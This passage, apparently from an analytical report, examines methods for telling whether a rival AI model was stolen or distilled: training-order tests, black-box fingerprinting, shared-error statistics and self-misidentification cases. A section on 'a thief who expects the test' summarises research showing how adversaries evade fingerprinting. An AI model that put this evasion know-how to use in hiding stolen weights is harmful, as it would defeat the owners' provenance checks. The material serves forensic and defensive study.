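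OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. In July 2025, Google introduced token probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). In 2026, users on Google's developer forum reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had suddenly stopped working for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. A reply in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* confirms that Google removed it from the Gemini 3 series on purpose. Users disagree about whether the older 2.5 models still have it.

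OpenAI returns probabilities for some models, although O'Reilly describes a blanket refusal. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tested GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4 in 2026 got the chosen token's probability from every model. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives, while the others often gave an error when asked for two or more. At least some of these tests ran with reasoning switched off, and for other GPT-5 models the API returns a message that probabilities are not supported with reasoning models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists reasoning settings from "low" to "max" and no way to turn reasoning off, so that model probably returns no probabilities. Microsoft's documentation also lists logit bias among the features that reasoning models lack. An investigator may therefore be unable to get the thousands of probabilities that a signature check needs,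 even from a model that returns a few.

Providers are also shutting down the older models that researchers measured. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that Finlayson and colleagues studied in 2024.

An investigator needs probabilities from the suspect's own service, but a thief can withhold them. Leading companies withhold them too, so a refusal is not a sign of guilt. Repeated sampling can't give the investigator a signature either, because it reveals the probabilities of common tokens but not of the thousands of rare ones. For example, a token with a probability of one in a billion would appear about once in a billion samples.

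### The order of the training data

A different test needs only rough estimates of the probabilities and can still work after extensive further training. Kuditipudi and colleagues named it after the palimpsest, a reused parchment that keeps traces of older writing. Later training partly overwrites what a model learned earlier, so the finished model tends to give slightly higher probabilities to passages from late in its training. If the owner shuffled the training data at random, an unconnected model's probabilities should show no relation to the owner's training order.

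The owner samples n passages from its training data and notes when each one appeared. It then obtains the suspect's probability for each passage and divides it by the probability from an unconnected reference model, because some passages are easier to predict than others. The test statistic is

ρ = the rank correlation between log(suspect's probability ÷ reference probability) and position in training.

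The rank correlation ρ is 1 if both lists put the passages in the same order, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. If the suspect model is unconnected to the owner's, ρ√((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²)), where n is the number of passages, follows a t-distribution, so the owner can calculate a p-value without making reshuffled copies.

The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages to detect them. A correlation of 0.01 gives a p-value of about 0.16 over 10,000 passages, which is not statistically significant, and about 10^-23 over a million.

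Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that others had made by further training Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The p-value was 10^-8 or lower in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from small Pythia derivatives that had become much worse than their parent at predicting text. Unrelated models, including a Pythia model trained from a different random seed, gave p-values above 0.1. The test also revealed an apparent labelling error in Pythia-2.8B-deduped, a widely used model. It showed no correlation with the order of the deduplicated data named in its documentation, but the p-value for the order of the original data was about 10^-60.

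The data-order signal lasts far longer than a last-layer signature. After another 70,000 training steps, which doubled the length of Pythia-6.9B's run, the order of its earlier data still gave a p-value of about 10^-66. The order of an OLMo model's first pass through its data was still detectable after 2.3 trillion further tokens, with a p-value below 10^-4. A thief who wanted to keep most of a stolen model's value would have little reason to train it that much.

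The choice of reference model matters a lot. In one comparison using 20 million tokens, the p-value for Pythia-6.9B-deduped was 0.21 with no reference model, 0.008 with Llama 3 8B, and about 10^-19 with a Pythia model of the same size trained on nearly the same text in a different order. A frontier developer is unlikely to have trained a second model that way at full size, but a much smaller one may be enough, since a Pythia model with 410 million weights gave a p-value of about 10^-6.

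Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that 64 million tokens are typically enough for a p-value below 0.001. At May 2025 prices, testing a service like GPT-4.1 mini would cost about $180. Their calculation uses one output token per request, which implies about 56 million requests, so a rival might well notice and block them.

The test can also work when a service returns only text. The investigator sends the opening of a training passage and checks whether the suspect continues it with the real next token. Three million passages from OLMo-7B's data, with one reply to each, gave a p-value of about 0.0002. A commercial chatbot would be harder to test because it may answer the passage instead of continuing it. All the published results come from open models that the researchers ran themselves.

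A dishonest owner could fake the evidence by querying the suspect model, sorting the passages by the probabilities it returns and claiming to have trained its own model in that order. An owner should therefore deposit a dated record of the training order with a third party before anyone queries the suspect. To avoid exposing all the training data, the owner could disclose the order of only some of it, such as the Wikipedia articles, as Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest.

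### Would a distilled student trigger the training-order test?

Nobody has published a test of this on a distilled student, so the answer is uncertain. The p-value cannot settle the question, because a distilled student is not independent of the owner's training run.

A distilled student could plausibly pick up the signal too, because a teacher repeats phrases from its late training data slightly more often than phrases from its early data, and the student may train on billions of tokens of the teacher's text. The effect would probably be much weaker than in a stolen copy, since the student trains only on text the teacher generates. Distillers also tend to collect answers to questions, which may have little in common with the test passages. But with enough queries, even a very weak correlation gives a tiny p-value.

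The size of the correlation is therefore more useful than the p-value for telling theft from distillation. An owner could distil several students from its own model, further train several copies of it, and check which group's correlations are closer to the suspect's. Until someone does this, a low p-value is good evidence against independent training but doesn't help much in determining whether the rival took weights or outputs.

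### Testing text alone

The same idea still works, but less well, if an investigator has only text that the suspect may have written. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two methods for this case.

One test counts short sequences of up to eight tokens that the text shares with each batch of the owner's training data, then checks whether later batches have more matches. It needs no new training, but it needs a lot of text. For a Pythia checkpoint with 6.9 billion weights, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens, 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. After the model had trained for 10% more steps, the median with 19.2 million tokens rose to 0.04. The test might help to estimate how much of a social network's text comes from a model, but not to identify the author of a few posts.

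The other method needs far less text but more computing power. The owner goes back to a late checkpoint and repeats the end of the training run several times, shuffling the remaining data differently each time. The owner then tests whether the suspect text is more probable under the original model than under these retrained copies. With tiny models trained on children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for an approximate p-value below 0.001. With OLMo 2 7B and only two retrained copies, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more.

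Repeating the last 2% of a run like Olmo 3's would cost about $55,000 each time, and much more for a frontier model. In the small-model experiments, the method also stopped working once the suspect model had trained further on about 1% as much data as the original run used.

Both methods can show that a text came from the owner's model, but if the owner sells access to that model, any paying customer could have produced the text. A match therefore points to theft only if the owner never made the model available.

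## What can be learned from the text alone?

Many services return no probabilities, so an investigator has only the suspect model's written answers. A stolen copy should answer much as the original does, but good models that are unrelated also give the same answer to many questions, such as what the capital of France is.

Black-box fingerprinting uses prompts that draw unusual answers from the owner's model. The owner finds such prompts by testing its own model, sends them to the suspect model and counts the matching answers. It then compares that count with the counts for models known to be unrelated.

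*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) gives an example of how much the choice of prompts matters. It compared two suspect models with the original, Qwen2.5-7B. One was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba made from the original, and the other was the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B. On 40 random multiple-choice questions, the derived model gave the original's answer 32 times and the unrelated model 21 times. On 40 specially chosen questions, the counts were 39 and 10.

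### Finding unusual answers

Stemma chooses its questions from 3,000 in MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions. It looks for questions the owner's model gets wrong, because most good models share the right answers. Models tend to favour certain option letters, so the owner asks its model each question four times, moving the options so that each answer appears once under each letter. Stemma keeps a question if the owner's model gives the same wrong answer more than half the time and an unrelated model, Phi-3.5-mini, gives that answer less than half the time.

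The owner then keeps the 40 questions on which its model most strongly prefers a wrong answer that Phi-3.5-mini rarely gives. The suspect model answers these questions in all four arrangements, and its score is the share of the 160 replies that repeat the original's wrong answer. With a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 1% of unrelated pairs, the test caught 14% of related pairs using random questions, 44% using only questions that the original got wrong, and 88% using the full procedure.

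Hu and colleagues' method, LLMPrint, constructs a prompt for each of 300 pairs of similar words, such as "cat" and "dog". Each prompt starts with "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and ends with 20 tokens of apparent nonsense. A program keeps changing the nonsense until the owner's model is almost equally likely to output either word and seldom outputs any other. An unrelated model may favor the same word as the owner's model for some pairs, but it is unlikely to do so for nearly all of them.

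If m is the first word's score minus the second's, the program tries to minimise

log(1 + e^−m) + 0.5 × |m|.

This penalty is 0.69 when the two words tie, 0.81 when the first leads by 1 and 1.81 when it trails by 1. The program therefore favors near ties and penalizes the first word more for trailing than for leading. Another penalty applies if all the other words together become more likely than the first word. To test a suspect that returns only text, the investigator sends each prompt 100 times, for a total of 30,000 requests, and notes which word of the pair appears more often.

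A third approach measures how much a model's answers change when the prompt changes slightly. ZeroPrint, the method in *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), starts with two unfinished pieces of code and makes four variants of each by replacing three words with similar ones. The investigator sends each of the ten prompts to the model 20 times. A separate model converts every prompt and reply into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. If raising one of the prompt's numbers by 0.2 raises one of the reply's numbers by 0.6, the slope between them is 3. ZeroPrint estimates the slope for every pair of prompt and reply numbers, and treats two models as related if their tables of slopes are strongly correlated.

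Shao and colleagues justify this with a theorem that a neuron's slope carries more than four times as much information about its weight as its output does. The theorem covers a single neuron and relies on an approximation. ZeroPrint's table has about 590,000 slopes, which it estimates from only four changes to each piece of code, so most of the table depends on how the method fills in values that those changes don't determine.

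### How often the methods find a copy

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 56 public models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. The models formed seven groups, each containing a pretrained model and seven others derived from it by further training, merging or quantisation. They compared 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated pairs. Stemma identified 86 of the related pairs and wrongly flagged at most six of the unrelated ones. Three of the seven groups came from Alibaba's Qwen series, so some of the unrelated pairs had similar designs and training recipes.

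The threshold for this result came from the same 770 pairs, so an owner can't simply reuse it. The owner would have to set a threshold for its own model, using unrelated models of similar ability, before querying the suspect model.

LLMPrint's tests covered more suspects: 463 models with further training and 230 quantised ones, made from five originals with 135 million to 8 billion weights. Using text alone, it detected 81% to 98% of the derived models, depending on the original and the kind of change, and wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of the unrelated ones. For two larger originals, with 14 and 20 billion weights, it detected about 90% of the derived models and wrongly flagged no unrelated ones.

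Hu and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to damage the changes had done to the suspect models. This explanation fits the missed derivatives of Mistral-7B, which had lost an average of 22 percentage points on MMLU. It fits less well for Llama 3-8B, whose missed derivatives had lost only about 7 points, which a thief might well accept.

On LeafBench, a benchmark with 149 versions of models from seven families, ZeroPrint caught only 37% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. REEF, which compares internal activations, caught 63%. The weight fingerprint SELF caught 98% on a LeafBench set of 65 models. The comparison with SELF is rough because ZeroPrint's set included versions that differed only in their instructions or settings. Allowing more variants of each prompt improved ZeroPrint, but the gap remained large.

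At these rates, a Stemma match is about 88 times as likely for a derived model as for an unrelated one, and a ZeroPrint match about 37 times. A failure to match on Stemma is about eight times as likely for an unrelated model as for a derived one. For ZeroPrint that ratio is only about 1.6, so a failure to match is only weak evidence that the suspect is unrelated.

The published rates may not carry over to a new investigation. When Zhang and colleagues ran the other methods on Stemma's 770 pairs, ZeroPrint identified 19% of the related pairs and LLMPrint 7%. They had limited LLMPrint to 100 word pairs and 200 rounds of optimisation because the full version would have taken more than 240 days on one graphics card. The shorter optimisation probably explains little of the drop, since in Hu and colleagues' own trial the detection rate was 91% with 200 rounds and 94% with 500. Qiu and colleagues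 also ran LLMPrint, with access to the suspects' output scores, and found it 95% accurate. An owner would need to test a method on known derivatives of its own model to learn which of these figures applies.

### What the guarantees cover

Hu and colleagues say LLMPrint has statistical guarantees. They measure how often 13 unrelated models agree with the original, then set the threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the average. If the average were 50% and the standard deviation 5 points, a suspect would need to agree on at least 58.2% of the prompts. About 5% of unrelated models would pass this threshold if their scores followed a normal distribution.

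Thirteen models are too few to show whether the highest scores follow that distribution. Several of the 13 are also small and old, such as GPT-2 and OPT-350M, so their scores may be a poor guide to a modern rival's. The false-positive rate can also depend on how many times each prompt is sent. In one trial with Llama 3-8B, sending each prompt 200 times instead of 100 raised the rate from zero to 9.3%.

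Qiu and colleagues offer a more formal guarantee. Their method, Model Provenance Set, takes a suspect model and a list of candidate ancestors and is designed to identify all the true ancestors. It can use any measure of similarity. In one version, each model supplies the next token for about 100,000 unfinished sentences, and the method counts how often each candidate's token differs from the suspect's.

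The method then tests whether all the candidates are equally close to the suspect. For each sentence, it randomly shuffles the results among the candidates, which removes any real difference between them, and it repeats this 1,000 times. If the closest candidate in the actual results is closer to the suspect than the closest candidate in at least 95% of the shuffled results, the method classifies it as an ancestor, removes it from the list and tests the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate passes this test.

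They tested the method on 455 public models, nearly all with at most 3 billion weights. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, it found both in 96% of cases and named 2.1 models on average. As the number of prompts grows, the method is guaranteed to have at least a 95% chance of naming every true ancestor on the list.

That limits missed ancestors, but an accused company would care more about false accusations. Under a separate theorem, the method will name only the true ancestors if they are all closer to the suspect than any other candidate by a clear margin. The accused would probably contest that assumption. The proof of the main guarantee also defines the true ancestors as the candidates closest to the suspect on average. If the suspect were distilled from the closest candidate, that teacher would count as an ancestor even though the suspect had none of the teacher's weights.

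Qiu and colleagues also propose using the p-value as a "non-infringement score", with a high value supporting the accused. But a high p-value means only that no candidate stood out, which can happen even when the model was derived from another, because the true ancestor is missing from the list or the similarity is too faint to detect.

### Would a distilled student match too?

The error rates above come from comparing derived models with unrelated ones. To find out whether these methods can tell theft from distillation, researchers would also have to test them on models that were trained on the owner's outputs but started from other weights. None of the four papers reports such a test.

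Three of them include distilled models, but count each as related to the model that supplied its starting weights. For example, one of Stemma's suspect models is a Mistral-7B model trained on the output of a DeepSeek model. Zhang and colleagues label it as related to Mistral-7B and never compare it with the DeepSeek model.

| Method | Distilled students in the test | How the researchers labelled them |
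|---|---|---|
| Stemma | One in each of six groups | Related to the model they started from; no teacher among the originals |
| LLMPrint | No separate category; one of the five originals was itself a student | The student counted as an original; its teacher was not among the five |
| ZeroPrint | Yes, as one of 13 ways of adapting a model | Related to the base model |
| Model Provenance Set | Yes, if the maker listed a base model | Related to the listed base model |

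These labels are reasonable for tracing weights, but with them a 1% false-positive rate does not measure how often a student would match its teacher.

*WoE Wrote It?* showed experimentally that watermarks can pass from a teacher model to its student. Fingerprints that nobody planted might too. If students usually scored above the threshold for a match, a match would do little to distinguish theft from distillation. Some researchers want fingerprints to detect students. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), for example, lists unauthorised distillation among the threats that a fingerprint should catch.

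Distilled models may match the owner's model on some kinds of fingerprint more than others, though this is an untested guess. A model trained on the owner's answers to exam questions could easily pick up the wrong answers Stemma looks for. It would be less likely to pick up LLMPrint's near-ties, because nobody would normally collect answers to those nonsense prompts.

An owner can test whether a fingerprint separates theft from distillation by distilling students from its own model and from others, then running the fingerprint on all of them. *WoE Wrote It?* recommends a similar test for watermarks, after finding that students of unmarked models triggered false alarms slightly more often than intended. If the owner's students score well below its further-trained copies, a high score would favour theft. Without this check, a match shows only that the suspect probably got something from the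 owner, which could be weights or outputs. A match could also mean that the suspect is a relay passing prompts to the owner's own model.

### Hidden instructions, settings and further training

A chat service usually adds text to a user's message before passing it to the model, including markers that show who is speaking and often a system prompt, a set of instructions the user doesn't see. These additions alone can ruin a fingerprint. Zhang and colleagues tested an older method that checks whether two models continue sentences with the same next token. For pretrained originals, a related pair scored higher than an unrelated pair 99% of the time when every model received plain text. This fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, when the originals received plain text but most suspects received chat formatting.

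One version of Model Provenance Set relies on the same measure, and Qiu and colleagues tested it on open models they ran themselves. Their results may overstate how well it would work on a commercial chat service. An owner can reduce the problem by building the fingerprint from the chat version of its own model, but the owner can't know the rival's hidden instructions.

Stemma was much more robust to such changes. Zhang and colleagues ran seven chat models with different system prompts, assigned characters, instructions to reason step by step, retrieved documents and sampling settings. Stemma identified 93.5% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. This is higher than in its main test, perhaps because these changes did not alter the weights. Using multiple-choice questions probably helps too, since a model can word its reply differently and still choose the same option.

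A service's sampling settings usually make it pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Repeating each prompt averages out much of this variation. With ZeroPrint, a related pair of models scored higher than an unrelated pair 61% of the time when the investigator sent each prompt once, and 72% with 20 repetitions.

Some owners plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give secret answers to secret questions. Further training can remove this fingerprint, even if nobody intends it to. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) tested two older fingerprints of this kind on three models. Adding a system prompt stopped one from working in two of the models. After further training on French conversations, that fingerprint was gone from all three, and the other survived in only one, where it worked 40% of the time.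 The paper's own fingerprint, a statistical pattern that appears only in answers on certain subjects, survived every test.

Fingerprints that nobody planted also fade. Qiu and colleagues found that models resemble their direct parents more than their grandparents. Over two generations, agreement on the next token faded faster than similarity of meaning, so an investigator who expects heavy further training should compare meanings.

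These experiments used models far smaller than a frontier model. A frontier model gets most MMLU questions right, which would leave few wrong answers for Stemma to use. The owner would need harder questions. Many frontier models also write a long reasoning trace before answering, while Stemma uses only the first 16 tokens of a reply and LLMPrint uses only the first token. Both methods would probably need changes, and their published error rates would no longer apply.

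### A thief who expects the test

Stemma's results assume that the provider, even if it knows how the method works, doesn't know the 40 questions and doesn't change its model or service to avoid detection. That may be realistic for a company that has ignored a licence, but it is less realistic for a thief running a stolen frontier model, who would have the motive and technical skill to hide the theft.

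Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, studied this kind of adversary, who has the model's weights and knows the published fingerprinting method but not the owner's secret choices. The adversary also has no other model of equal quality to answer in the stolen one's place. The researchers attacked ten fingerprinting schemes, trying to evade detection while keeping the model useful to customers.

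Eight of the ten schemes failed on every fingerprint query, and the other two failed on 94% and 65% of queries. The attacks usually lowered the model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than a tenth. The tests used Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 8 billion weights.

Many of the schemes were weak because they relied on an exact memorised answer, or on questions that looked nothing like an ordinary customer's. Nasery and colleagues recommend natural-looking questions and a test that doesn't depend on exact wording. They also recommend keeping fingerprints independent, so that exposing one doesn't expose the rest.

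The watermark that failed on 65% of queries was of the same kind as one that had passed all its developers' tests, including some with an active adversary. This kind of watermark did worse against attacks designed specifically for it. An owner could still combine the weak signals from many answers.

None of the four methods discussed here was among the ten, and eight of the ten plant something in the model, which these four do not. The results therefore don't show that Stemma or LLMPrint would fail in the same way. Stemma already follows some of the advice, since its questions look natural and don't require exact wording. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could change its model's behaviour on the public question set they used, and they suggest mixing several sources or writing private questions.

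Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint against deliberate evasion, using derivatives of Llama 3-8B that it had already detected. It still detected 97% of them when the adversary knew only the general idea. This fell to 17% when the adversary also knew the opening instruction and the optimisation settings, and to zero when the adversary had the actual prompts. They conclude that the method is robust, but the 17% is worrying because their paper publishes both the instruction and the settings. An owner should choose different ones and keep them secret. Keeping them secret is harder after a test, because the suspect's operator can record every prompt.

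Deliberate evasion mainly causes missed matches, because a thief has no reason to make a stolen model look more like the original. It therefore weakens a negative result much more than a positive one. The model's owner, however, has an interest in finding a match, and could query the suspect model first and then pick the prompts on which the two models happened to agree. As with the training order, the owner can answer this objection by depositing the prompts, expected answers and threshold with a third party before the test. The owner should also disclose how many services it tested, because at a 1% false-positive rate, about one in every hundred unrelated services would match by chance.

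Zhang and colleagues say a Stemma score should not be the sole basis for attribution or enforcement. They recommend weighing it alongside licences, development records and other technical evidence.

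## Do shared errors and quirks show copying?

Stemma relies on shared wrong answers, as teachers do when they suspect copying. If two students both write that Canberra is the capital of Australia, they may both simply know the answer. If both write "Wagga Wagga", one may well have copied from the other, because few people would make that mistake on their own. If both write "Sydney", that is very weak evidence of copying, because the mistake is common. How much a shared error proves therefore depends on how often people, or models, make it independently.

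### Invented entries and copied exam answers

Publishers of maps and reference books have long planted false entries to catch copyists. In the 1930s an American map company, General Drafting, invented a hamlet called Agloe at a road junction in New York State. Agloe later appeared on a map from a competitor, Rand McNally, which looked like proof of copying. But Rand McNally could show that an Agloe General Store stood at the junction. The store's owners had taken the name from a map, so a surveyor could record Agloe without copying anyone.

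A planted entry can prove copying without proving a legal wrong. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, put four fictitious listings in its directory, and they later appeared in a directory published by Feist. This showed that Feist had copied from Rural, but the US Supreme Court ruled in Feist's favour in 1991 because copyright does not protect bare facts such as names and telephone numbers.

Exam boards look for copying in mistakes that nobody planted. One of their statistics, the K-index, counts how often the suspected copier chose the same wrong option as the suspected source. It then estimates how likely that many matches would be for other candidates with the same number of wrong answers. The comparison is with real candidates rather than random guessers because real candidates tend to fall for the same tempting options. Investigators usually want other evidence too, such as a seating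 plan showing that one candidate could see the other's paper. For a suspected stolen model, the equivalent would be evidence that the rival could have obtained the weights.

### The Llama3-V case

In May 2024 a small team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Users soon noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a downloadable model from the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University. According to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), the two had very similar code with some variable names changed. They also shared a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), including special symbols that ModelBest had added.

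Similar code was weak evidence, since both teams had built on Meta's Llama 3. ModelBest then pointed out that both models could read characters from the Tsinghua bamboo slips, Chinese texts from the Warring States period (475–221 BC), and misread them in the same ways. Building on Llama 3 could not explain this ability. The MiniCPM team had spent months scanning the characters and labelling them by hand. TMTPost's *Stanford AI Team Apologizes For Plagiarizing Chinese University's Model* quotes Liu Zhiyuan, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, as saying that the team had never made this data public. South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model* reports that the two students admitted their architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's and apologised.

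The models' shared ability to read the bamboo slips was good evidence of copying because it ruled out the usual reasons two models share a skill. No public dataset taught this one, and the ancestor that the models openly shared did not have it. Distillation could have passed it on only if the Llama3-V team had shown MiniCPM many images of the slips and trained on its readings, which would have been a strange way to build a general image model.

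The investigators also had both models' weights. The technology site BestHub reports that MiniCPM's weights ran under Llama3-V's code once someone renamed the variables, and that adding a little random noise to the weights produced a model that behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V. An owner whose rival offers only a closed service could compare the two models' errors but not their weights.

### How often unrelated models make the same mistake

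If two models both answer a four-option question wrong, and each chooses independently and evenly among the three wrong options, the chance that they choose the same one is one in three.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared this figure with results from real models. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the average was 42%, while guessing evenly among the wrong options would have given 13%. Nearly every pair exceeded the guessing rate.

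An accuser who used the one-in-three baseline would therefore mistake ordinary agreement between models for evidence of theft. Two independent guessers would match on 60 or more of 100 questions less than once in ten million trials, but real models match on 60 on average.

Much of the excess agreement may come from the questions. Suppose one wrong option is tempting and attracts three-quarters of all wrong answers, while the other two attract an eighth each. When two unrelated models both answer wrongly, they would then pick the same option with probability 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125², or about 59%.

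The rate also rises with accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions that both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points. Frontier models are all highly accurate, so an owner should expect a high rate of matching errors between two of them even if they are unrelated.

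This changes how strongly each match suggests copying. In the Helm data, two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong, so we can suppose that a stolen copy would do the same.

| Baseline for an unrelated model | Effect of one matching error on the odds of copying | Effect of ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (even guessing) | × 2.9 | × 43,000 |
| 74% (two accurate models) | × 1.3 | × 15 |

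With the realistic baseline, a mismatch is almost nine times as likely for an unrelated model as for the copy, so a single mismatch outweighs several matches. The figures for ten matches also assume that the questions are independent. If several questions test the same misconception, the matches are even weaker evidence of copying.

A large enough set of errors can still show a connection. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They differed on only about four of roughly 3,100 such questions. Tempting wrong options can't plausibly explain so much agreement. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. One company might have licensed the other's model, one service might have forwarded requests to the other, or someone might have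 entered the same results twice. The answers alone don't show which of these happened.

### Why strong models err alike

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy. Their measure, CAPA, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they would be expected to agree on 65.3%. If they agree on 80% instead, CAPA is 0.147 ÷ 0.347, or 0.42. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version uses the probabilities the models give to each option, where available.

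Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group that came from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Comparing only across developers excludes models that a company derived from its own earlier ones, but not distillation between companies. The trend was stronger among models post-trained to follow instructions. Developers often use other models' answers at that stage, so some of the convergence may come from distillation.

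The same pattern appears outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of real events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three competing companies. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which asked models to estimate quantities, different models' errors correlated at 0.37 to 0.60, depending on the dataset, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found a family effect in models that take images as well as text, with correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. Even there the difference is small, so correlated errors are a poor guide to whether one model descends from another.

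An investigator can do better by setting a separate baseline for each question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates how often two wrong answers to a question coincide among all the other models, and uses that rate to adjust the score of the pair being compared. Suppose other models' wrong answers coincide 90% of the time on one question and 35% on another, while a copy's wrong answers match the original's 97% of the time on both. A match on the first question is then about 1.1 times as likely for a copy as for another model, and a match on the second is about 2.8 times as likely.

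Questions differ widely in how often models choose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 ten-option questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share varied by question and was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%. When every model gives the same "wrong" answer, the answer key may be at fault. Such false errors probably make up a larger share of strong models' errors, because strong models make fewer real ones.

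Some shared errors come from the layout of the test. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which stayed with the letters when Ali reordered the options. This pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Rotating the options, as Stemma does, removes much of the effect.

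### Similar answers to open questions

Models can also resemble one another when a question has no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) argues that different companies' models converge on the same ideas. In its best-known example, the paper reports that when many models were asked to write a metaphor about time, their answers fell into two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

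Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that the answers did not fall into two clusters. They also objected that Jiang and colleagues had compared the similarity of answers to one prompt with that of answers to unrelated prompts. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter baseline, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. Similarly, an accuser who puts two similar essays side by side needs to compare them with other models' essays on the same subject.

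Rare answers that two models share are more informative than common ones. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models from one-word replies to simple requests. For example, where most models give "lavender", one may repeatedly give "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground. Of 96 services tested with this method, 92 matched the model they claimed to offer. A rival model that repeatedly gave a dozen of the same rare answers as the owner's model would deserve investigation, though it might have learned them through distillation.

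### Models that give a competitor's name

The quirk that attracts the most public attention is a model identifying itself as another company's model. In January 2026, users noticed that Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, sometimes identified itself as Anthropic's model, Claude. Ji and Pedone, in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, called this a signal that Moonshot had trained it on data from Anthropic. Its successor, Kimi K3, did the same in July. GenK's *Kimi K3 của Trung Quốc bất ngờ tự nhận là Claude* (2026) relied on a conversation shared on social media, and Moonshot had not commented.

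Others repeated the observation more carefully. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that K3, when asked who it was on 17 July with no system prompt, answered "Claude" in four of ten runs, which is consistent with a true rate of about 17% to 69%. Three days later it gave that answer in none of 40 runs, probably because Moonshot had changed the service.

Many models sometimes misidentify themselves. *Who do LLMs self identify as* asked 190 models short identity questions in eight languages. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, although only about 8% of all answers were wrong. The Kimi models were unusually consistent in their errors. When K2, a later version of K2, and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time. An earlier test of 102 models, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, found that K2.5 named another model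 39% of the time. The Claude replies are therefore probably not random slips, but a model could come to call itself Claude in at least three ways.

Ordinary web text can lead a model to misidentify itself. The web is full of conversations with well-known chatbots, and a model trained on it may learn that an AI assistant is usually called ChatGPT or Claude. Some versions of Claude, when asked in Chinese, have said they were Qwen or DeepSeek. In tests reported in the model reseller ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, Claude Opus 4.8 identified its maker correctly every time in English but only 67% of the time in simplified Chinese. Chinese web text is a likelier explanation than Anthropic stealing DeepSeek's weights.

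The Chinese company iFlytek gave a similar explanation when its Spark model appeared to name OpenAI as its developer. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found this kind of confusion in seven of 27 models. The seven models' answers otherwise differed greatly from those of the models they named, so Li and colleagues attributed the confusion to hallucination rather than copying. This is good evidence that the companies weren't running each other's models, but it doesn't rule out distillation, since a student model can differ greatly from its teacher.

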